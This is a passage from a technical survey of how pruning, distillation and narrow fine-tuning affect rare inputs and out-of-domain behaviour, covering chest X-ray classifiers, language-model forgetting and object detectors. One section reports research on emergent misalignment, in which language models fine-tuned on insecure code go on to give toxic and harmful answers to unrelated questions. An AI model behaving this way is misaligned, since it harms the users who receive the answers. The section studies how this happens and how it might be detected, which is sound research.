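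Chest X-rays allow a more direct test because some diseases are hundreds of times more common than others. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) pruned networks trained on two large X-ray collections, again with 30 training runs on each. They measured average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks X-rays that show a disease above those that do not. Average precision, averaged over all diseases, did not fall significantly until they had removed 65% of the weights for one collection and 60% for the other.

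Pruning generally reduced performance on rare diseases earlier than on common ones. The researchers recorded the level of pruning at which average precision for each disease had fallen by 20% of its original value. The rank correlation between this level and the disease's frequency in training was 0.61 on one collection and 0.93 on the other, where 1 would mean that diseases reached this loss strictly in order of rarity. The researchers also examined the 5% of X-rays on which full and heavily pruned networks disagreed most. The five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times more common among these than among the rest.

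Diseases that often occurred in the same patient also tended to have scores that declined in similar ways. For example, the scores for emphysema and pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs) declined more similarly than their frequencies alone would predict. A rare disease's score may therefore fall less if the disease shares visible signs with a more common one.

That study used only one pruning method, removing the weights closest to zero without retraining the network. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested whether the pattern depends on the method. They compared four pruning methods on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using two network designs, three training runs each and up to 95% pruning. In the X-ray training data, the most common label, "no finding",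 appeared 44,625 times, while pneumomediastinum appeared 88 times.

With all four pruning methods, accuracy generally fell earlier and further on rarer conditions, although some conditions did not follow the trend. SNIP, which keeps the weights that most affect the training loss, best preserved accuracy on rare conditions. Removing the smallest weights worked fairly well at first but failed abruptly at high levels of pruning, while removing weights at random did serious damage early on. The methods can't be compared fairly because only SNIP and one other method trained the network after pruning. Even with that training, rare conditions remained at a disadvantage.

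Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns many overlapping ways to recognise a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove something it needs to recognise the rare disease. This explanation fits Feldman's argument, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Both medical studies probably overstate the effect of rarity because they measure loss as a percentage fall in average precision. Random guessing achieves an average precision about equal to the condition's frequency in the test data. In Khalid and colleagues' X-ray test set, that baseline is about 0.38 for "no finding" and 0.003 for the rarest condition, a calcified aorta. A network that had lost all its ability would therefore show a much larger percentage fall for calcified aorta than for "no finding". Holste and colleagues' disagreement result does not depend on average precision,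 so it is stronger evidence that rare conditions are more vulnerable.

Neither medical study tested distillation, and both list it as future work. A small student has limited capacity, like a pruned network, but it is also trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which may help it use that capacity better.

### When distillation helps more on unfamiliar text

The strongest evidence against a general link between distillation and narrowness comes from language models. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, used distillation during pretraining, the broad first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens of educational web text. Each teacher then helped to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens from the same source. The student learned from both the actual next token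 and the teacher's probabilities:

loss = (1 − α) × prediction loss + α × distillation loss

The researchers tried values of α from 0.2 to 1 and compared each student with an identical model trained on the same text without a teacher (α = 0). Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They tested the models on held-out text from the training source (in-domain) and on 11 other collections (out-of-domain), including court judgments, biomedical questions, program code and text in several languages.

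Distillation improved perplexity by up to 8.9% out of domain and up to 4.3% in domain. Even a teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text and differing only in its random seed, improved perplexity by 3.5% out of domain and 1.0% in domain. With a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, the student's perplexity was 0.3% worse in domain but still 1.6% better out of domain. These figures use the best α for each type of test, but Lu and Liu report the same findings with a single α for all types.

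The student was still much weaker than the best teachers. The 8-billion-parameter teacher behind the 8.9% gain had a perplexity of 8.1 in domain and 10.6 out of domain. The comparison model without a teacher had 12.2 and 15.7, so the reported gains put the student at about 11.7 and 14.3. The out-of-domain estimate is rough because Lu and Liu averaged the percentage gains over the 11 collections. The student's perplexity was therefore about 44% higher than the teacher's in domain and 35% higher out of domain, which suggests that distillation doesn't always concentrate its losses on unfamiliar text.

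But a stronger teacher did not always help more. When Lu and Liu trained the 8-billion-parameter teacher on 300 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the student's out-of-domain gain fell from 8.9% to 7.2%. They conclude that a teacher has to suit its student, and that the teacher's own score is a poor guide to what the student will learn.

### How both findings can hold

Part of the conflict arises because Awal and colleagues compared students with their teachers, while Lu and Liu's percentages compare students with models of the same size that had no teacher. A student can be worse than its teacher but still better than a model of its own size trained without one. For code models too, *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) reports that distilled students consistently did better than ordinarily fine-tuned models, on tasks that included recognising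 equivalent code. Distillation is therefore usually a good choice for a developer limited to a small model. But a developer replacing a large model that already works needs to compare the replacement with that model to see what is lost.

The comparison does not explain everything, since Lu and Liu's student also performed fairly well relative to its teacher outside its domain. The breadth of the data probably matters more. Their student was trained on 50 billion tokens of varied web text, which very likely included some law, medicine and mathematics. Much of the "out-of-domain" text was probably scarce in training rather than absent, so the distillation loss gave it some weight. A student trained only to compare pairs of programs gets no such exposure.

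The degree of compression also differed greatly. Lu and Liu's largest teacher had fewer than five times as many parameters as the student, whereas Compressor can make CodeBERT's file about 160 times smaller. If Feldman is right, extreme compression should do the most harm on rare subtypes. The purpose differed too, because pretraining produces a general model for others to adapt, so its developers want good predictions on all kinds of text. Developers who distil a model for one task usually choose the data and design to do well on that task, and may gain nothing measurable from preserving anything else.

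Perplexity is an average, so a student can predict court judgments better overall and still get worse at an unusual type of case, just as the X-ray networks kept their mean score while losing accuracy on rare diseases. Lu and Liu's results are good evidence that distillation can improve performance across whole unfamiliar domains, but they do not show what happens to rare cases within those domains.

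An experiment could separate these explanations by distilling one teacher into two identical students, one on broad data and one on task data alone, and comparing both with the teacher on common, rare and absent types of input. The broadly trained student should keep far more of the teacher's ability on rare inputs if coverage is the main problem. If the main problem is capacity, both students should lose much of that ability, and only a larger student would help.

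## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour outside its domain

Fine-tuning can overwrite abilities a model already had. The network uses the same weights for every input, so an update that improves the answer to a common input can also change the answer to a rare one.

### Features that no longer fit the output layer

Most layers of an image classifier turn the picture into numbers that describe it, called features. The output layer multiplies the features by weights to score each class. To adapt a pretrained network to a new task, developers often attach a new output layer with random or zero weights and then train all the layers together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs while raising it on familiar ones.

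Kumar and colleagues proved that narrow fine-tuning can make a linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, less accurate on other inputs. Training changes the network's features only along directions that occur in the training data, but the output layer applies to every input. The features and the output layer change together to suit the narrow data, so the output layer no longer fits the features of other inputs, which remain as pretraining left them. The researchers call this feature distortion.

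An example with two inputs, x1 and x2, shows how it happens. Suppose that the right answer is x1 + x2 and that pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, x1 + x2. The network multiplies this feature by an output weight v, which starts at 0. In the narrow data, x2 is always 0. The output is:

output = v × (b·x1 + c·x2), where b and c both start at 1

1. Since x2 is 0 in every training example, c has no effect on the loss and stays at 1.
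2. Training raises v and b together until v × b = 1, when the output is right for every training example.
3. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, b² − v² keeps its starting value of 1.
4. Together, v × b = 1 and b² − v² = 1 give v = 0.786 and b = 1.272.

The feature is now 1.272·x1 + x2. For the input (1, 0), the output is 0.786 × 1.272 = 1, which is correct, but for (0, 1) it is 0.786 instead of 1. No test on data like the training data can reveal this error. Stopping training early would not help, because v rises from 0 to 0.786 and never reaches 1. If v had started at 2, the final output for (0, 1) would have been about 1.82, so the output can be too low or too high.

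If the developer trains only the output weight, it settles at 1 and the network is right for every input. Training all the layers after that changes nothing, because no error remains to correct. This is the remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose: train the output layer first, and then everything. In their general proof, the lower bound on the OOD error grows with

φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|

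where v₀ holds the output layer's starting weights and v\* the ideal ones. In the example φ² is 1 at the start, but 0 once the output weight has been trained on its own.

Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on ten shifts between training and test data. They trained one network to recognise bears from pictures of black and sloth bears, then tested it on brown and polar bears. They trained another on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy over six in-domain and ten out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets.

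| Layers trained | In-domain | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Three of the ten shifts account for most of the 7-point out-of-distribution gap between the first two rows. The largest gap was on the shift from sketches to photographs, paintings and clip art, where training all layers together gave 55.5% and training only the output layer gave 79.7%. Training all layers together did better on the two test sets built to resemble the training data closely.

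The account therefore applies when the shift is large. It also requires good pretrained features, because training only the output layer leaves any faults in the features uncorrected. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network, training the whole network gave 71% accuracy on the unfamiliar animals, while training only the output layer gave 66%.

The mechanism was less clear-cut in real networks than in the linear one. On the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of in-domain images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that out-of-distribution features move less, but here they moved nearly as far. Training the output layer first gave better evidence for the mechanism, because it reduced both movements to about a seventeenth or less and accuracy on unfamiliar animals rose from 77.8% to 82.6%.

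### Abilities hidden by low scores

Fine-tuning can also make an ability look lost when the features that support it are intact. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took classifiers trained on many classes, fine-tuned them on half of those classes in a new style of image, such as sketches, and tested them on all the classes in that style. On two ImageNet variants, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the fine-tuned classes but fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the classes left out of fine-tuning.

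To check the features without the output layer, the researchers averaged the features of some held-out images of each class and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. By this measure, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after it. The network had learned something about sketches from half the classes that also helped with the other half.

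The fault lay in the scores. For an absent class such as "cat", the classifier's probability is a product of two factors:

P(cat) = P(any absent class) × P(cat, given that it is an absent class)

The second factor remained accurate. When Mai and colleagues let the model choose only among absent classes, it did at least as well as before fine-tuning. The first factor collapsed because an absent class is never the right answer during fine-tuning, so training lowers the scores of all absent classes by almost the same amount, which preserves their order.

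Adding a constant γ to the score of every absent class can therefore restore much of the accuracy. Hinton and colleagues corrected their student model's bias against threes in a similar way, but they needed test data to choose the correction. Mai and colleagues found two ways to estimate γ from the fine-tuning data alone. One measures the average gap between the scores of absent classes and those of incorrect fine-tuned classes. The other treats some fine-tuned classes as absent and picks the γ that balances accuracy between those classes and the rest.

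The first method raised accuracy on absent classes from 3.5% to 30.5% and lowered it on the fine-tuned classes by one point. The second raised it to 54.0% on absent classes but lowered it by 21 points on the fine-tuned ones. By the formula for total error, the first method improves overall accuracy only if absent classes make up more than about 3.6% of inputs, and the second only if they make up more than about 30%. If they make up 1%, either method lowers overall accuracy, though it may still reduce total harm.

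The correction can restore only classes that the model already has a label for, and the developer must know which ones the fine-tuning data lacked. The gains were smaller when the fine-tuning data contained few classes, or closely related ones, such as breeds of dog when the absent classes included televisions and trucks. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, did noticeable damage unless the learning rate was small.

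### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts can be right, because the experiments differ. Kumar and colleagues attached a new output layer and tested familiar classes in unfamiliar kinds of image. Mai and colleagues kept the existing output layer and tested absent classes in the style used for fine-tuning. Raising the scores of absent classes is not an option in Kumar and colleagues' setting, because no classes are absent. A polar bear, for example, still belongs to the class "bear", which was in the training data.

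A developer with some labelled examples of the rare inputs can test whether a model's scores or its features are at fault. The easiest test is to add a constant to the scores of the classes absent from the fine-tuning data. If that restores most of the lost accuracy, the scores were the problem. If it doesn't, the developer can freeze the features and fit a new output layer to rare and common inputs together, then do the same with the original model's features. If the fine-tuned features do as well as the original ones on rare inputs, they still carry the necessary information. If they do clearly worse, fine-tuning has damaged them.

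The new output layer has to fit both kinds of input. In the two-input example, a weight of 1 gives the right answer at (0, 1) but gives 1.272 at (1, 0), and no single weight is right for both. Because the feature looks undamaged at (0, 1), a test on rare inputs alone would not reveal the distortion.

### How much language models forget

Fine-tuning a language model usually keeps its existing output layer, which mostly avoids the problem of a badly matched new one. Recent studies have instead compared training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

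In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task at a time and measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. The supervised models learned from a larger model's correct answers. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on task | RL: loss elsewhere |
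|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training also improved instruction following more than RL did, which could explain part of its greater loss elsewhere. This cannot explain the arithmetic results, where RL gained more than twice as much as supervised training and lost nothing elsewhere.

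RL differs from supervised training in several ways, and Chen and colleagues tested them separately. RL often includes a penalty for departing from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm learned less and still forgot little. The most important factor was on-policy data, meaning training answers generated by the model in its current state. Supervised training on answers generated by the original model still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

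Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that RL forgets less, both in language models and in a simulated robot. They trained the robot's policy to pick up a can and then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. To explain the difference, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model's answers on the new task:

KL = average over new-task inputs of [sum over answers of p(original) × log(p(original) / p(fine-tuned))]

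Here p is the probability each model assigns to an answer. A small experiment shows why this distance can vary between models that perform equally well. A network learned to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. RL could reward whichever even digit the network already favoured, whereas the supervised label for a picture of a 4 might be an 8, which is correct but requires a larger change.

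In that experiment, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing. Changes in weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activations explained 52% to 55%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise KL led to even less forgetting than RL, so the advantage is not specific to RL. For the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

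That makes KL a useful warning sign, since a developer can measure it without knowing which abilities are at risk. But Chen and colleagues found that the relationship between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL does not fully predict forgetting. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, supervised training led to faster learning but disrupted more of the internal circuits that earlier abilities relied on.

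The style of the training answers may matter as well as their content. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a linear model giving one-token answers, that supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the style of the examples. This is a possible cause of forgetting in larger models, but the proof does not estimate how much forgetting it would cause there.

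### Low-rank adapters, learning rates and old data

Low-rank adapters (LoRA), the small add-on matrices that Tu and colleagues also tried, limit how far fine-tuning can change a model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared them with full fine-tuning on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, as it learned several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA, compared with 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so here the adapters preserved old skills partly by learning new ones less well. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found more forgetting with larger adapter matrices.

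A lower learning rate has a similar drawback. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it reduced forgetting, but supervised training then reached lower accuracy on its target task, even with more passes through the data. A lower rate can also do more damage to other abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked reasoning. After one pass, its score for following instructions had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher learning rate, and to 40.5% at one-fifth of that rate. A second pass at the lower rate restored some other abilities, but instruction following rose only to 41.6%. The model may have been stuck partway through learning a new way to answer.

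Mixing in some of the original training data addresses the cause more directly, because old kinds of input count towards the loss again. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that this greatly reduced forgetting and made high learning rates usable. A developer without the original data can use the model to generate text that approximates it.

### Large losses in experiments, smaller ones in released models

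The size of the loss varies widely between studies. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general-ability scores by an average of 33.2 points. *CapTrack* (2026) found an average decline of about 4% after RL on legal material, and a larger decline after supervised training. Two sets of models in *Typhoon-S* (2026), each trained by RL on a single specialised benchmark, showed no severe loss of general ability.

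Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 combinations of model and further training that developers actually use. They counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, because gains on other questions can hide these losses in the average. On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes come from guessing, so the researchers subtracted an estimate:

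forgetting by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With k = 4 options and 80% accuracy both times, this is 1.3% of questions. After the correction, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with the largest losses in culture and factual knowledge. Supervised and RL training on worked reasoning produced similar patterns, whereas they differed in the experiments by Chen and Shenfeld and their colleagues. The most likely reason is that developers of widely used models train on large, varied datasets and check many abilities before release. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own narrow data may do neither, so the larger losses are probably a better guide to its risk.

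Some of this forgetting may be reversible. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that, when asked to name a US president, can add code to the answer or put the answer inside code. Showing the models a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem, so they still had the knowledge. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), a Llama model's score on a set of science questions fell from 80% to 70% late in supervised training and returned to 80% after RL. Its score on common-sense questions fell from 81% to 62% and recovered only to 69%. As with Mai and colleagues' absent classes, a low score can mean that the model no longer produces an answer it could still give. A user with a rare input gets a wrong answer either way, but the developer may be able to fix the problem with much less work than retraining.

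### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on programming requests answered with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

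Two control experiments suggest that narrowness alone did not cause this effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The second control is especially informative because the code was still insecure, but the context gave a harmless reason for writing it. The affected models had apparently learned something general about what kind of assistant would write insecure code without such a reason.

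*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarises later experiments in which Turner and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with medical, financial and extreme-sports data, and with low-rank adapters. Limiting how much of a model can change therefore does not reliably prevent it. Soligo and colleagues found that the internal activations of separately fine-tuned models changed in similar directions, and used a direction from one model to suppress misaligned behaviour in another.

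One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning on narrow data makes a harmful one more likely to appear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by identifying the relevant internal structure before any misaligned fine-tuning, then intervening on it and using random structures as controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that misaligned training strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those linked to refusal and empathy. But most of the strongly changed features had no obvious connection with alignment, so the persona explanation covers only part of what training did.

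The effect may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. Much of the models' apparent, almost immediate recovery after a few well-behaved examples came from differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The researchers also found no internal change that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin.

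Accuracy tests can detect lost ability but can miss emergent misalignment, even if they cover many subjects, because they measure what a model can do when asked for a correct answer. A misaligned model might pass a chemistry exam and still give a user dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. To detect misalignment, a developer also has to ask open questions outside the training domain and judge the intent and consequences of the replies.

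A change in behaviour may also involve a loss of ability. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning merely makes a bad character more likely or also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve the original model's questionnaire answers in a range of assigned characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, the harmful behaviour would not depend on losing the ability to keep characters apart.

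## Object detectors after fine-tuning: what they miss and what can be restored

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and names the object. When it misses one, it outputs nothing, so the rest of the system has no low confidence score to act on. Researchers can also measure a detector's ability to find objects separately from its ability to name them. *Losing the name before the box* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) measured how narrow fine-tuning affects both abilities.

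### Boxes, names and proposal coverage

Researchers compare a predicted box with the true one by their intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Identical boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If a box 100 pixels square moves 20 pixels sideways, the old and new positions share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.67. The shifted box counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.7.

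Detectors are usually scored by average precision. For each class, the evaluator sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list. A box is correct only if it overlaps a real object of that class closely enough. Average precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, averaged as the list finds more of the objects. A detector's overall score is the mean over all classes. *TIDE* (2020), which introduced a tool for sorting detection errors, argues that this single number does not show which kinds of error occurred. In a tumour scan, for example, finding the tumour matters more than drawing its box exactly, because a doctor can correct the box.

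Proposal coverage leaves names out. A detector generates many candidate boxes, or proposals, before it settles on its final output. Konan, Liang and Yin (2022), in *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals*, used the share of new kinds of object that such proposals find to compare detector designs. Bui and colleagues used a similar measure to compare a single detector with its own fine-tuned versions:

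proposal coverage = objects that at least one of the top 300 boxes overlaps closely enough / all objects counted

They report it at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The stricter threshold is useful because the share of objects found at 0.5 is only weakly related to a detector's final performance, according to *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015).

### Accuracy rises while proposal coverage falls

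The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOX, RF-DETR and OWLv2) on three narrow domains: tabletop scenes from a camera on a robot arm (22 classes), car parts and damage (22 classes), and blood cells (3 classes). Each domain had 247 images, 185 of them for training. They then tested the detectors on photographs from COCO, a collection with 80 everyday categories, all of which appeared in the detectors' pretraining data. The main test covered 21,861 objects from categories outside the class lists of all three domains.

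The table gives proposal coverage of those objects, in per cent, for two of the domains. Most figures are averages over five training runs.

| Detector | Narrow domain | Before, IoU 0.5 | After, IoU 0.5 | Points lost at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR | Tabletop | 98.46 | 97.17 | 5.12 |
| RF-DETR | Cars | 98.46 | 92.60 | 12.00 |
| YOLOX | Tabletop | 92.09 | 82.34 | 12.87 |
| YOLOX | Cars | 92.09 | 74.13 | 23.79 |
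| Faster R-CNN | Tabletop | 95.10 | 85.14 | 17.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | Cars | 95.10 | 78.71 | 30.08 |
| OWLv2 | Tabletop | 97.96 | 78.00 | 52.24 |

OWLv2 fell from 90.06% to 37.82% at IoU 0.7, while its in-domain average precision rose from 63.79 to 79.77. The largest loss in the study was 63.35 points, for YOLOX on blood cells. Every run also showed a loss on two other photograph collections.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. OWLv2's five runs lost between 9.5% and 33.9% of their original proposal coverage at IoU 0.5. RF-DETR may look robust partly because it produces only 300 candidates, so none of them can drop out of the top 300. It also did much worse on objects smaller than 256 square pixels, which the main test leaves out. One run lost 13.10 points on these objects, compared with 1.73 points on those in the main test.

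The missing names may not be the main cause of the loss. The COCO photographs also contain 2,225 objects from categories that the tabletop domain names. Tabletop fine-tuning reduced proposal coverage of these objects at IoU 0.7 by 12.4 points for Faster R-CNN and 42.2 points for OWLv2, about 70% and 80% of their respective losses on unnamed objects. The detectors became worse at finding even familiar kinds of objects in ordinary photographs, so the change of scene and camera probably matters a great deal. The study did not test unnamed objects in the narrow domain's own scenes, such as a stray tool on the robot's table. Developers would most want to know about that case, and the loss there could be smaller.

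### In-domain scores do not settle the matter

Two detectors can have the same in-domain score and differ widely outside the domain. Bui and colleagues compared two versions of YOLOX for the car domain, each with an average precision of 18.16. The version trained with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights found 61.13% of the unnamed objects at IoU 0.7. The other, a mixture of pretrained and fine-tuned weights whose scores they read off a curve, found 72.50%. No statistic from the in-domain test could have shown this difference, because the test images contain no labelled examples of those objects.

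In-domain accuracy was a poor guide to performance outside the domain in 110 runs of YOLOX and RF-DETR, which differed in how many layers they trained and in their random seeds. Models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too, but *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) notes that this pattern does not hold on every benchmark. When pairs of YOLOX versions were compared, the one with higher in-domain accuracy also had higher proposal coverage in only 12% to 21% of pairs. Training more layers improved the fit to the narrow domain but did more damage outside it, so a developer who picked the best in-domain score would usually have picked the more damaged detector. For RF-DETR, the two measures were almost unrelated.

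Testing on rare classes may not reveal the damage from fine-tuning either. In *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, the paper that introduced OWLv2, Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023) fine-tuned detectors on LVIS, a dataset with many rare classes, after removing the labels for those classes. One model's average precision on the rare classes rose from 34.9 to 44.6, but on 13 datasets from other fields it fell from 53.0 to 50.1. Minderer and colleagues suggest that many rare classes in LVIS resemble common ones, so training on "bird" also helps with "heron" and "puffin". The longer they fine-tuned the detectors, the more precision fell on the other datasets.

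In-domain tests can reveal that fine-tuning has made a detector worse at the task it was meant to improve, but only if the developer also tests the original model. Bui and colleagues prepared a further domain from 247 photographs in Pascal VOC, whose 20 classes all appear in COCO. The pretrained detector scored 74.20 on the held-out images, and the fine-tuned one scored only 55.30. One fine-tuning run scored 99.21 on its own training images, so it had largely memorised them. Tabletop runs memorised their images just as thoroughly, but the pretrained detector had scored only 2.31 in that domain, which left far more room for improvement. The researchers left the Pascal VOC domain out of their other results.

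### Why names fail before boxes

Only OWLv2 allowed a direct comparison between naming objects and finding them. It matches parts of an image with words, so a user can still ask it for a "dog" after fine-tuning on 22 other classes. The other three detectors had received new output layers with no label for "dog". On the 21,861 unnamed objects, OWLv2's average precision fell from 55.64 to 7.17, a loss of 87%, while its proposal coverage at IoU 0.5 fell by a fifth. Across six choices of which layers to train, average precision fell by a larger proportion than coverage in every run.

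That order partly follows from how the measures work. A correct detection needs both a box and a name, so losing a box also lowers average precision. The gap also depends on how closely a box must fit, and at IoU 0.7 OWLv2 lost 58% of its proposal coverage. But missing boxes cannot account for most of the fall in average precision, because the detector places a roughly correct box on 78% of the objects.

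The likely reason is that training a detector to call a region "mug" lowers the scores of other names for it, whereas drawing a good box around a mug is much the same task as drawing one around a vase. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar explanation for their results in *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector*. They taught Faster R-CNN 20 classes in four stages and exchanged parts between the versions from different stages. When the first version used proposals from the last one, its average precision on the original classes fell only from 77.4 to 76.1. The part that adjusts the boxes also changed little, but the part that names them quickly lost its ability to recognise earlier classes.

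Wu and colleagues drew every stage from the same collection of images, so only the classes changed. In Bui and colleagues' experiment, the kind of image changed too, and the proposals got worse as well. The part of a detector that fails therefore seems to depend on how the new data differs from the old.

### Which objects are lost, and how

Bui and colleagues also tested three of the detectors on 752 LVIS categories, 61 of which correspond to COCO classes from pretraining. At IoU 0.5, proposal coverage fell by 2.75 to 9.31 points for those 61 categories and rose by 2.51 to 4.51 points for the other 691.

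The share of objects that the detectors found in each group before fine-tuning may explain much of this difference. For illustration, suppose a fine-tuned detector misses 12% of the objects it used to find and finds 20% of those it used to miss. Its detection rate would fall from 95% to 84.6% in one group but rise from 50% to 54% in another. A model with two such rates correctly predicted which groups would gain and which would lose on all three detectors, although it failed to predict how losses vary with object size. The gain on the 691 categories therefore need not mean that fine-tuning taught the detectors anything about them.

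The main result is about retention, because every object in that test belonged to a category from pretraining. It does not show how a detector responds to objects that are new to both pretraining and fine-tuning. The results on the 691 categories come closer to showing this, and they give no sign that fine-tuning makes such objects harder to find. But these objects may have appeared without labels in the pretraining images, so they may not have been new to the detectors.

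The fine-tuned detector still placed boxes on most of the lost objects but ranked those boxes too low to keep. YOLOX produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image. When the researchers counted all of them instead of the top 300, the loss at IoU 0.5 shrank from 10.50 points to 0.82 in the tabletop domain and from 17.82 to 2.36 in the car domain. At IoU 0.7, between a third and a half of the loss remained because the boxes for those objects had moved.

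To separate the two effects, the researchers combined one version's choice of candidates with the other version's box positions. At IoU 0.5, the changed choice accounted for 60% to 82% of the loss in YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and the moved boxes for 1% to 16%. At IoU 0.7, the changed choice was still the larger factor in YOLOX, but the moved boxes were the larger factor in Faster R-CNN. Better ranking could recover an object whose box is still good, but it cannot correct a displaced box. Rescaling the confidence scores does not help if it keeps their order, because the same 300 boxes still rank highest.

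*Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) gives a possible explanation for the poor ranking, which is that a detector trained on labels for only some classes learns to treat every unlabelled object as background. Bui and colleagues tested this by ignoring unlabelled regions during fine-tuning if the pretrained detector classified them as containing an object. This recovered only 4.6% to 15.7% of the loss at IoU 0.5. Making the same change in a second part of Faster R-CNN raised the recovery to about a fifth. The explanation therefore accounts for part of the loss, but most of it has some other cause.

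### Mixing the old weights back in

Freezing some layers, a common way to protect a pretrained model, did not work reliably here. For RF-DETR, training every layer did less damage than training only some of them. For Faster R-CNN in the car domain, freezing the main image-processing layers while training the proposal stage lowered the score by 36.98 points at IoU 0.7, compared with 30.08 for training everything.

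Weight interpolation worked more consistently. It requires no further training, only the two sets of weights from before and after fine-tuning. With p as the pretrained share, each weight becomes:

mixed weight = p × pretrained weight + (1 − p) × fine-tuned weight

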